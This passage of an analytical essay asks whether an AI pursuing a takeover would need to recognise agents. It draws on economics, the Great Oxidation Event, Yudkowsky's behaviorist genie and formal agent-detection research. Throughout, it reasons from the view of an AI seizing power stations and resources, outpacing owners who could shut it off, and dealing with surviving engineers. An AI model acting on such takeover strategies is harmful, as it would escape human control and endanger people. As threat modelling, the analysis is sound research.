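An AI that acted on its own forecasts would run into the same problem. Suppose it has learned from years of records that mines sell 3% more copper when the price rises by 5%. It starts buying copper on a huge scale, which raises the price. The mine owners conclude that a single buyer is after everything and hold their copper back for a better price, so the pattern in the records no longer holds once the AI acts on it.

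The AI could try to keep up by constantly re-estimating how people behave. Lucas granted that economists' short-term forecasts were good, partly because forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors, and he thought that people usually adapt slowly. An AI that updated its estimates every minute might stay ahead of a ministry that meets once a week. But some policies change behaviour immediately. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, which makes people spend a larger share of what they have left. Seizing a power station would probably change people's behaviour at least as abruptly.

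An AI could also keep records of the reactions themselves. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) found that driving in US cities increases in proportion to the length of interstate lanes. Adding 10% more lanes therefore leads to about 10% more driving, by residents, businesses and people who move to the area. A planner who knows this law can predict, without asking why anybody drives, that the new lanes won't ease the jams as they would if traffic were fixed.

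McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved something similar for economic policy. Their proof covers a general family of linearised models, in which effects are proportional to their causes. In these models, a researcher who has measured how the economy responds to surprise policy changes, and to news of future ones, can work out what would happen under a different policy rule. The answer is robust to Lucas's critique.

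Both approaches need similar events to have happened before. American cities have built many roads, but there are no records of an AI taking over a country's electricity. A linear approximation is also least reliable for changes that large.

Lucas's argument doesn't entirely favour the concept of agency either. He thought that no model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies, so governments that want to predict how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence. An AI acting in secret could not do this with copper traders. It could attribute beliefs and desires to every trader and still not know how they would respond to a buyer they had never heard of, though it would at least know that its old records no longer applied.

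### Changes that affect everything alike

An AI doesn't have to predict how anyone will react if no reaction can stop it. A well-known natural example began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen rose rapidly in Earth's atmosphere. *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event* (Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue, 2015) attributes this rise to cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste.

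*The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* cites sulphur-isotope models which imply that the earlier atmosphere had at most about a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen. By 2.1 billion years ago the level had reached 1% to 5% of today's, according to *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue*. That is an increase of at least a thousandfold.

Most life until then had lived without free oxygen, which damages unprotected cells. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* reports that scientists think the change caused large-scale extinction among such organisms. This is hard to check because microbes of that age left few fossils. The study of sulphur cycling offers indirect evidence from a present-day site that resembles the early Earth. Microbial communities there were extremely diverse where there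 was no oxygen and markedly less diverse in water exposed to it, a difference the researchers attributed to oxygen. This evidence comes from living microbes at one site, so it is a poor guide to how many species died out.

Cyanobacteria did not identify competitors, and the oxygen they produced reached whatever was there, including themselves. *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* (Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues, 2019) describes oxygen as toxic to all life, although its build-up also allowed many oxygen-using organisms, including animals, to flourish. Early-branching cyanobacteria still grow faster under a simulated oxygen-free atmosphere, so their ancestors may have made conditions worse for themselves. Every organism faced the same change, and its survival depended on how well protected it was.

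An AI could do something comparable if it altered conditions that everyone depends on, either deliberately or as a by-product of its growth. It would only have to be less vulnerable to the change than its opponents, and would not need to know who they were or which things were agents.

The comparison fails because people can sometimes find the source of a harmful change and stop it, which microbes could not do. Microbes could only evolve new enzymes and chemical pathways over many generations, or survive in places that oxygen didn't reach. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible. An AI that altered the environment as slowly as those chemicals did would have to deal with people trying to prevent it.

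People don't always stop a threat they understand. They have known for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and emissions have risen for most of that time. So an AI might succeed in making a change that people understood if stopping it was expensive or needed many countries to agree. But its success would then depend on what people want and how they bargain, and it would be taking a large risk if it didn't know those things.

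The cyanobacteria also had no goal, since oxygen was just their waste. They show that something can transform a planet without recognising anyone, but not that it can steer the change toward a particular result. An AI seeking resources would need to do that, and early on it would probably need power stations and factories to keep running. A change that harmed everyone would harm the engineers the AI depended on. An indiscriminate approach therefore suits an AI that already has its own industry.

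### The behaviorist genie

In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with enormous technical ability whose designers have deliberately kept it from understanding minds. A genie, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie doesn't model minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. It might have a crude model of how often its operators send it instructions, but no detailed model of what they are thinking.

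The restriction is meant to make the AI safer. An AI that understood its programmers very well could manipulate them. If it simulated a person in enough detail, the simulation might be conscious, and the AI could harm it (Yudkowsky calls this "mindcrime"). The AI might also reason about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and give in to threats it imagines them making.

The idea appears again in *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a repost of a fictional text that *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* attributes to a story by Yudkowsky. The engineers in the story have worked out how to build a limited AI in an emergency, and one of their more than a dozen rules is that it must not model other minds in accurate detail. They worry that an accurate model of a hostile mind would contain thoughts designed to break the AI, and that these might leak out. They also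 want the AI to think about different subjects separately, so that it doesn't reason about its operators while it designs a molecular tool. The engineers allow that they might fail to implement the rule against modeling minds.

Yudkowsky thinks that such an AI, if it understood material objects and technology extremely well, would be capable of "some important classes of pivotal achievement", meaning feats large enough to change the situation. He gives no argument or example, but a weak form of the claim is plausible. A far cheaper way of generating electricity would transform the world economy, and its design depends on physics and engineering rather than on anyone's opinions.

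But a great technical achievement doesn't by itself give control of resources. The genie's users choose the task and decide what to do with the result. If a company used the genie's design to dominate the electricity market, its managers, not the genie, would deal with regulators and rivals, relying on their own knowledge of people. A genie acting alone would have to get its power stations built and protect them, with little idea of how anybody would respond. It would do best with plans that people had already worked out for it. Yudkowsky's claim therefore supports the view that an AI could do much of the work of a takeover without understanding minds, but gives less support to the view that such an AI could manage the whole takeover.

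Yudkowsky acknowledges that builders of a behaviorist genie would still have to work out most of the theory of safe genies, including how to make an AI that lets people correct it. They would also have to enforce the restriction, and he sees two broad ways to do so.

In one design, the AI may modify itself, and it switches to an approved model when it detects that a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds. This requires the AI to recognise reliably when it is modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect. On Earth, people affect almost everything an AI might want, including the price of copper and the level of a dammed river. Yudkowsky expects alien civilisations to be easier to exclude, because none are visible and leaving them out shouldn't affect the rest of the AI's model of the world.

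In the other design, the AI uses a known algorithm and can't improve itself, and its builders have shaped it to be bad at modelling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it. That takes a lot of vigilance, because if the AI opened a new area of human modelling every second, the monitors would have 86,400 to check each day.

Both designs still need to identify agents. To keep minds out of its models, the self-modifying genie would have to be excellent at distinguishing agents from non-agents, and then avoid predicting the agents. In the other design, the monitors identify the agents. An AI that lacked the concept of an agent would be less safe, because nothing would prevent it from accidentally building a detailed model of a person while trying to predict the price of copper.

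An anonymous commenter on the entry calls the whole idea improbable and would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is under control until it starts to think about people, since such a flaw would suggest something deeply wrong with it. Like many of the doubts about later research on avoiding human models, these are objections to building a behaviorist genie for safety, and they don't show that one would be weak.

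### A chess engine's opponent

A chess engine faces an opponent in every game, unlike the genie, which has no opponents or at least leaves its users to deal with them. The best engines beat every human player, even though those players try hard to win and adapt their plans to the engine's moves.

A classic engine works by search. It lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, then scores each final position. It assumes that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns, and that the opponent will choose the one with the lowest. Suppose that after move A the opponent can reach a position worth +5 to the engine or one worth −3, and after move B the options are +1 and 0. The engine values A at −3 and B at 0, so it plays B.

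The program appears to contain a very small theory of an agent. Many programmers write no separate code for the opponent. They run the routine that chooses the engine's own moves and multiply the score by −1 at each turn. This small theory still improves the engine's play, since an engine that ignored the opponent's goal would choose A.

But the engine's designers supplied this opponent. They built in the assumptions that there are two sides, that they take turns, and that whatever is good for one is bad for the other. The search would treat RandomBlue, the player that picks its moves at random, exactly as it treats Deep Blue. It also wouldn't account for a spectator about to pull out the plug, even though that would affect the result more than anything on the board. So the engine uses an assumption about an agent without being able to identify one. Learning to play doesn't change this by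 itself. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became extremely strong at chess by playing against itself, but its designers gave it the rules, which already include a second player.

Commenters on *Why do we care about agency for alignment*, an online discussion, disagree about whether to regard the chess engine Stockfish as an agent. One thinks doing so helps predict who will win, as with Deep Blue. Another, who took agency to mean the capacity to set one's own final goals, didn't see how it helps. Even if Stockfish is an agent, it has never had to recognise an agent.

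Nobody would give an AI a list of the players in a struggle over resources. The AI could do without one by treating the entire outside world as a single opponent that always makes the reply that is worst for the AI, much as engineers design a bridge for the heaviest load it might ever carry. It would then be ready for both floods and saboteurs without having to tell them apart.

Planning for the worst possible reply works in chess because the rules allow only a few dozen replies in a typical position, and the worst of them is a strong move by the opponent. In the outside world, the worst that could happen next week includes lightning striking every substation the AI relies on. An AI that prepared for that would never get anything done, so it has to assume that lightning isn't being aimed at it.

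Suppose ten power lines supply the AI's data centre, one of which carries half the electricity. A storm that brings down one line at random has a one in ten chance of hitting the main one. A saboteur who can cut one line and knows which matters most will almost certainly choose that one. The AI will protect the main line too little if it assumes the saboteur picks at random, and it will waste money on improbable disasters if it assumes every storm picks its target. To spend its money well, the AI must work out which threats choose their targets, which is most of what it takes to identify agents.

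It could avoid the problem by having so much power to spare that losing the main line would make no difference.

### The benefits of a large lead

Spare capacity also strengthens the other arguments. An AI rich enough to ignore the price of copper can tolerate forecasts that fail when the sellers react. A planet-wide change is hard to resist if it happens faster than people can understand it and agree on a response. A behaviorist genie's technology is most likely to be decisive if nobody else can copy or block it. All four arguments work best for an AI that is far ahead of everyone else, has no opponents, or is already past the stage at which people could resist.

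These arguments are therefore a good answer to the claim that identifying agents is logically necessary, but a weaker one to the claim that it is necessary in practice. An AI that starts in somebody else's data centre, on electricity that it buys from a utility, doesn't have such a lead yet and has to gain one while the owners can still cut it off. The arguments are strongest if the lead comes very quickly. If it takes years, the AI must correctly judge how the people around it will react during that time.

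Even a large lead may not last. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. A dominant AI would then have a reason to treat people differently from cows or rivers, although none of them could hurt it directly. If it relied on a change that affected everything alike, it would also have to account for survivors. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in places without it, where they are no danger to cyanobacteria. But a few hundred engineers in a shelter might be a danger to the AI, and it would have to tell their shelter from an empty one.

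## How agents can be told apart from other things

An AI that had to find the engineers' shelter among a hundred sealed bunkers could look for warm air, radio signals or fresh tyre tracks. These clues wouldn't reveal a rival AI in a rented data centre or a company that exists mostly on paper. To be good at identifying agents in general, the AI would need a test that works on people, AIs and companies, and on kinds of agent it has never met.

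A superintelligent AI could miss an agent, for example by blaming bad weather for a series of cut cables, or see one that isn't there, for example by treating storm damage as sabotage. False alarms are hard to avoid if agents are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 faults on the AI's power lines is sabotage and storms cause the rest, and its test correctly identifies 99% of sabotage and 99% of storm damage. Among 1,000 faults, it will probably detect the sabotage, but it will also raise about ten false alarms, so roughly nine in ten alarms will be false.

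An AI might try to find agents by looking for unlikely outcomes, using Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation. Demski (2023) pointed out in *Meaning & Agency* that this measure needs a baseline without steering, which may not match an observer's actual beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives a passenger to the airport. The baseline is that the friend turns randomly at every junction, which would make arrival unlikely. But the passenger expects to arrive whichever way his friend turns, so the arrival is not surprising given his actual beliefs.

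To work out the score, the passenger has to forget his friend's aim while keeping everything he knows about the streets and the traffic. Demski suspected that any general algorithm for doing this would contain an "agency detector", because it has to identify the agent before it can leave the agent out. The measure is therefore more useful for checking an agent that somebody has already found than for finding one. Similarly, an AI that came across a warehouse full of copper would have to decide whose purchases to leave out before it could work out how unlikely the hoard was without steering.

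### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that doesn't need such a baseline. The test is whether a system would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test.

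Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

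An investigator who doesn't yet know whether the mouse is an agent starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another:

choice → position → cheese

A ball that rolls onto one of the two outer squares would produce much the same diagram. The investigator then adds a variable for the mechanism behind each variable in the diagram. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its policy, the one behind its position is how slippery the floor is, and the one behind whether it gets the cheese is how often the cheese is on the right.

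The investigator then experiments on two variables at a time. She holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes too. When the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the mouse starts to choose left. It also starts to choose left if the ice gets so bad that it lands on the wrong side 75% of the time, because choosing left is then more likely to take it to the right. Both experiments produce an arrow into the mouse's policy. A ball would roll as before, so the mechanism behind its movement would get no such arrow. The investigator keeps each change in place over many trials, so that the mouse can notice it and settle into a new habit.

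The investigator still has to find out why the mouse responds. Suppose somebody carries it to a random square regardless of its choice. If it stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because its choice made a difference. If the mouse can instead move as before but gets cheese at random wherever it stands, it stops responding to the ice, so it had cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a goal. The investigator has found an agent and learned what it wants without knowing in advance that an agent was there.

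Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram if agents respond optimally to every change and do not switch between equally good options for no reason, and if the investigator can set each mechanism at will. The proof also assumes that each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent. When a human and a robot share one goal, the procedure merges them into one agent.

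The procedure can also miss an agent whose action affects its goal only through someone else's response. For example, a regulator who cares only about a company's emissions might set a fine that directly affects only the company's profit. The procedure would treat the regulator's choice as a chance event. An AI that relied on the procedure could then overlook an official who could shut it down.

The test gives odd answers about machines. If somebody rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about AI systems trained by reward. The training process is an agent, but the finished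 policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. A rival AI that could read about a change and adjust without retraining would presumably pass the test. One that couldn't might still be very good at seizing power stations, so ignoring it because it failed the test would be a mistake.

An AI on Earth could run crude versions of these experiments, such as closing a road to see whether the lorries find another, or raising its offer for copper to see who responds. But it can't change how a cabinet's decisions affect an election to find out what the cabinet wants. Its experiments might also warn the people it was testing. A commenter on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it shows only through the behaviour it is meant to explain. The commenter also objected that people can change their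 policy in response to a single event. The test treats policies as fixed within each trial, so it could give the wrong result for anyone who changes plan partway through.

### Two explanations of a walk

An AI that can't experiment can still watch. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, designed a test that needs only a record of what a system observed and did. It compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent explanation gives a goal and predicts whatever would further it. If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is

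*A*/(*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability that the agent explanations gave to the recorded behaviour and *D* is the probability that the device explanations gave to it.

Suppose an observer watches a walker take ten steps east across a grid. The walker could be an agent that seeks one of 100 cells and makes the right move 90% of the time, or a device set to move in one of four directions with the same reliability. Once the cell or direction is specified, both explanations predict each step equally well. But the observer has to pick one cell out of 100 and only one direction out of four, so the device explanation is favored by 25 to 1.

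Now suppose a wall blocks the walker's path, and the only way round it is to step north, carry on east and step back south. The agent explanation gives the steps north and south a probability of 0.9 each, because each is the right move at that point. The device explanation gives them only 1/30 each, because the three directions other than east share the remaining 10%. Each step therefore favours the agent explanation by a factor of 27, and the two together by a factor of 729, which more than makes up for the device explanation's lead.

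| | Agent: seeks one of 100 cells | Device: always goes one of four ways | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps east | 0.9¹⁰/100 ≈ 0.0035 | 0.9¹⁰/4 ≈ 0.087 | Device leads 25 to 1 |
| The same, plus two sideways steps round a wall | 0.9¹²/100 ≈ 0.0028 | 0.9¹⁰ × (1/30)²/4 ≈ 0.0001 | Agent leads about 29 to 1 |

This calculation counts only the cell the walker reached as a possible goal. Orseau and his co-authors add up the probabilities for every possible goal, which strengthens the agent explanation. If five cells farther along the row fitted the walk just as well, the device's lead on open ground would shrink to about 4 to 1. The starting odds matter even more. An observer who initially thought both explanations equally likely should be about 97% sure after the detour that the walker is an agent. If only one moving object in 1,000 is an agent, the observer should be about 3% sure after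 the same detour.

The result also depends on which devices the observer has considered as explanations. A river that meets a dam may find a way round it, but "water flows downhill" predicts the detour without any goal. The walker's detour is evidence of a goal only because the rival explanation, that the walker moves in a fixed direction, predicts movement around walls poorly. So an AI that knew little physics would tend to see agents where there were none, and would make this mistake less often if it knew much more.

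Orseau and colleagues' experiments allowed for much cleverer devices. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four balloons. A device could react to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which makes 24 combinations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal. The test favoured a device by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and it also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the test favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the test still favoured an agent, because a device would have been very unlikely to get there at all.

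The experiments also show that whether something looks like an agent depends heavily on how agents are modelled. One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that change their minds, and then it looked overwhelmingly like an agent. An AI that assumed every rival would stick to one plan could likewise mistake a rival that changed plans for a device.

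Kenton and colleagues criticise this approach because it considers only what a system actually does. The rock that fits the pipe could be mistaken for an agent, since nobody has tried a wider pipe. They add that the approach fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. A single yes-or-no choice takes one bit to describe, and citing a goal cannot shorten that description.

The amount of computation available also matters. Orseau and his co-authors considered an ideal observer that favours shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. For such an observer, a device explanation can include a general program for pursuing goals. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, so the evidence for an agent can't grow beyond a fixed limit, however long the record. This is similar to the problem with Nozick's Martians, but in formal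 terms. Penalising slow programs, which an AI with limited computation would have to do anyway, largely restores the distinction between agents and devices.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

These tests don't measure how strongly a system pursues its goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues objected that the test in *Discovering Agents* only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. Their own measure scores how much a suggested goal helps to predict a system's behaviour.

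The calculation starts with a goal and considers every level of competence at it, from hopeless to perfect. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that would do that well, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the competence. In a single decision, this gives each option a probability proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is how well the option is expected to serve the goal and *β* is the level of competence. The score is then

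average of [ln *P*(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of options, *P* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the system made, and *β* has whatever value predicts best. The second term is what an observer would get by guessing at random.

For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and go towards it 80% of the time. The best model also assigns 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's location. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the goal in question.

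The measure compares a goal with random moves but doesn't check whether a simpler rule would explain the behavior. The comparison of agents and devices does, so the two can disagree. On open ground, a walker that always goes east gets the highest possible score, 10 ln 4 (about 13.9), for the goal of reaching the cell ten steps away. In the comparison of agents and devices, however, "always goes east" was the better explanation by 25 to 1.

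MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell as the agent made more random moves. It also fell when the researchers made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Many ways of behaving lead to an easy goal, so reaching it is weak evidence that anything was trying to. Similarly, we learn little about a mining company's managers from its profit in a year when every mine makes money.

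Some of the measure's acknowledged limits would cause problems for an AI competing for resources. The observer must be able to run different behaviours in the environment, so a record of behaviour alone isn't enough. The calculation may be intractable for large systems. A system can also score low because nobody thought to measure the thing it cares about. Conversely, any system with fixed responses scores the maximum if the observer allows the system's own actions to count as its goal, so the rock in the pipe would get a perfect score for staying where it is.

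### The choice of a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this dependence on the observer's choices in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of these four properties requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

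The boundary between a system and its surroundings can depend on what the system is doing. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output can be said to have the goal of giving that output. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed table of responses is adaptive if giving different outputs for different inputs is enough, but not if the table itself has to change.

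The argument is philosophical, and Abel and his co-authors leave a formal proof and even a precise definition of a frame to later work. It is convincing that observers have to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good for a given purpose. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and drivers can still use it to avoid collisions. Abel and his co-authors suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett, and an AI that wants good predictions already has that standard.

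Frames cause trouble when they leave out a relevant variable. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the investigator includes. If a decision is missing from the diagram, the procedure labels its effects as decisions. For example, if a manager decides where the guards patrol and the AI has left her out of its model, it will treat the patrols as the decision and may try to bribe a guard who has no say in where he patrols. This is an ordinary modelling mistake, and the AI could discover it when its predictions about the guards failed.

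An AI looking for agents in a firm can use more than one boundary. If it draws the boundary around the whole company, it finds one agent that raises its prices when copper becomes scarce. If it draws a boundary around each employee, it may find 2,000 agents, some of whose goals differ from the company's. The first boundary is better for forecasting the price of copper, and the second is better for finding someone to bribe.

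An ant colony may look like an agent at one level of detail and not at another. A short rule describes much of what an ant on a scent trail does, so the ant resembles a device. But the colony shifts its traffic when somebody moves the food, much as the mouse does when the cheese moves. According to Kenton and his co-authors, the level of detail in a model can affect whether the procedure finds agents in it. An AI that studied each ant closely could therefore fail to identify the colony as an agent. It could also miss a crowd of simple programs that together behave like a capable rival.

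A black hole is not an agent, although it resembles Flint's optimising systems, which go from many starting configurations to few final ones. It gathers matter, and in standard theory it settles into a state that its mass, spin and charge describe completely, whatever fell in. But it fails the test of adaptation, because it would keep absorbing matter regardless of what that led to, and the equations of gravity predict its behaviour better than any goal could.

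### Whether agency is a natural kind

Some critics make a stronger claim, that agency isn't a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided up rather than what people find useful. The critics compare agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that whether somebody is the same person as forty years ago is a question about other facts, and that "the same person" is a convenient summary of those facts that can fail in unusual cases. "Agent" may likewise summarise facts about how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and processes information. This summary works well for people but may mislead when applied to AIs.

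The critics mainly worry that those who treat agency as a natural kind tend to assume that real agents maximise a utility function, a single numerical ranking of all outcomes, and that people are defective versions of this ideal. A standard argument for this assumption is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up with what they started with, but poorer. The critics reply that a person can avoid this without ranking everything. For example, someone with no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can refuse any swap that isn't a clear improvement.

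Defenders answer that this is an argument about rationality, and that many accounts of agency don't involve utility at all. They also think the critics' standard for a natural kind may be too strict. If a natural kind is any category that is useful in science, agency qualifies as much as many biological concepts do. One defender argues that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any creature that can move, sense and handle things.

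Researchers also haven't agreed on where the boundary between agents and other things lies. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained in 1995 that the word resisted a universal definition. Their "weak notion" of agency required autonomy, perception, initiative and the ability to interact with other agents, and their stronger one added properties such as belief and obligation. An AI that couldn't interact with other agents would not be an agent even under the weak notion. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a broader definition that includes bacteria and all other living organisms.

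An AI that only wants to make predictions doesn't need to decide whether bacteria are agents, because it can learn how they respond to antibiotics without classifying them. The question matters if the AI relies on a general concept of agency to deal with unfamiliar cases, because traits that occur together in people may not occur together in other things. For example, a rival AI might plan brilliantly but not care whether it is switched off. If the first AI expected its rival to defend itself as a person would, it would waste effort on the wrong threat.

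Assuming that agents maximise utility can also produce errors. Suppose a mine owner has no preference between keeping her mine and selling it for £10 million. An AI that thinks she is maximising utility will conclude that she values the two equally and that one more pound will persuade her to sell. But if she can't compare a family business with a sum of money, she may turn down £10,000,001, and perhaps £11 million.

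### Goals that behaviour leaves open

Even after identifying the mine owner as an agent, the AI may not be able to tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives the value it places on each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy *π*:

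*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

Suppose the manager of a factory buys copper whenever the price falls below £7,000 a tonne. Four different explanations predict these same purchases. The obvious one is that she wants cheap copper and plans sensibly. She might instead hate cheap copper but always do the opposite of what would serve her. She might want nothing and follow a fixed rule, or she might value each of those exact purchases for its own sake.

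The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that the razor doesn't help. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns the sensible manager into the perverse one. The fixed rule and the love of exact purchases need little more than a description of the policy itself. A sensible explanation has to include more, such as how much an irrelevant number influences what she is willing to pay. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the silly ones, but only as a conjecture, and the comparison depends partly on the programming language.

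The result is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to learn what people value by watching them and then act on their behalf. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, its performance will be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward that fits the manager's behaviour. Designers have to supply assumptions about what people want or how they reason, because observation can't provide them.

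This problem matters much less for an AI that wants to take the manager's copper. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the manager's policy completely and can predict everything she will do. The observer still doesn't know what would be good for her, but an AI with no interest in that loses nothing. The sensible explanation of her behaviour and the perverse one lead to the same prediction about whether she will sell at £8,000.

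A real AI would have only a partial record of what the manager has done, so some explanations of her behaviour would no longer be equivalent. If she has never been offered aluminium, the theory that she wants cheap metal for her factory predicts how she would respond to an offer, but the theory that she loves those exact purchases of copper does not. The AI has to reject explanations that merely list her past behaviour, and it can do so by checking which ones predict new behaviour. It never has to choose between the sensible manager and her perverse double, because both would respond to the aluminium in the same way.

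### Agents that hide

An agent that hides is a more practical obstacle. A saboteur might cut power lines only during storms so that the weather gets the blame. If each storm takes down one of the AI's ten lines at random, the main line should fail in only one storm out of ten. If it fails in three storms in a row, that is 1,000 times more likely with a saboteur who always picks the main line than with weather alone. Even an observer who had put the chance of such sabotage at one in 1,000 should now consider it about as likely as not.

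To stay hidden, the saboteur has to pick lines at random, as storms do, and then does no more harm than a few extra storms. If an AI's only goal is accurate prediction, counting this saboteur as weather would make its predictions only slightly less accurate. But the mistake would do the AI great harm if the saboteur was waiting for the one night when it couldn't do without the main line.

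## Whether beating an opponent requires a model of it

An AI that can't tell whether a saboteur or the weather is cutting its power lines could look for a defence that works against both. Game theory shows when such a defence exists and what the AI gives up by using it. Where it exists, the AI can defend itself without an opponent model, a representation of how a particular other player chooses its actions.

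### A guarding game

Suppose the AI stores 3 tonnes of copper in depot A and 1 tonne in depot B. Every night there is a raid on one depot, and the AI can guard only one. A raid takes everything from an unguarded depot and nothing from a guarded one. The AI restocks by morning.

If the raids are random and hit each depot half the time, the AI should always guard A. It then loses 1 tonne on half the nights, an average of 0.5 tonnes a night, compared with 1.5 if it always guarded B. But a raider who adapts will notice the guards at A and raid B every time, which doubles the loss to 1 tonne a night.

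Against such a raider, the AI does better to guard A on three nights in four, chosen at random. A raid on A then succeeds one night in four and takes 3 tonnes, an average loss of 0.75 tonnes per raid. A raid on B succeeds three nights in four and takes 1 tonne, which also averages 0.75 tonnes. The raider can't raise this average by mixing the two. The drawback is that the AI now also loses an average of 0.75 tonnes to random raids.

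| Average loss per night | Random raids | Raider who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guard A three nights in four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An AI that mistakes a saboteur for the weather loses 1 tonne a night instead of 0.75, and one that mistakes the weather for a saboteur loses 0.75 instead of 0.5. Avoiding either mistake therefore saves 0.25 tonnes a night. The expected saving from telling the two apart is smaller, because the AI might have guessed right anyway. At even odds, both ways of guarding lose 0.75 on average, and an AI that always knew what it faced would lose 0.625. If there is only one chance in 1,000 that the raider adapts, the AI can always guard A, and finding out for certain would save it just 0.00025 tonnes a night on average.

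A detailed model of the opponent can be worth more than this. Suppose the raider alternates between A and B. An AI that spots the pattern can guard the right depot every night and lose nothing, which saves the full 0.75. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that a player needs some estimate of what the others will do to calculate its best response, and that the others may be changing their behaviour while it collects the data. The raider might even have set up the pattern as bait, in which case he would get 3 tonnes on the first night he broke it by going to A.

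### The minimax theorem

Guarding A on three nights in four is the AI's minimax strategy, the one that makes its worst possible result as good as it can be. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this type has such a strategy for each side, and that the two fit together. The theorem covers games with two players and a finite number of moves in which one player's loss is the other's gain (a "zero-sum" game). If *x* is the set of probabilities with which the defender chooses its moves, *y* is the same for the raider, and *L*(*x*, *y*) is the defender's average loss, then

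min over *x* of [max over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*)] = max over *y* of [min over *x* of *L*(*x*, *y*)]

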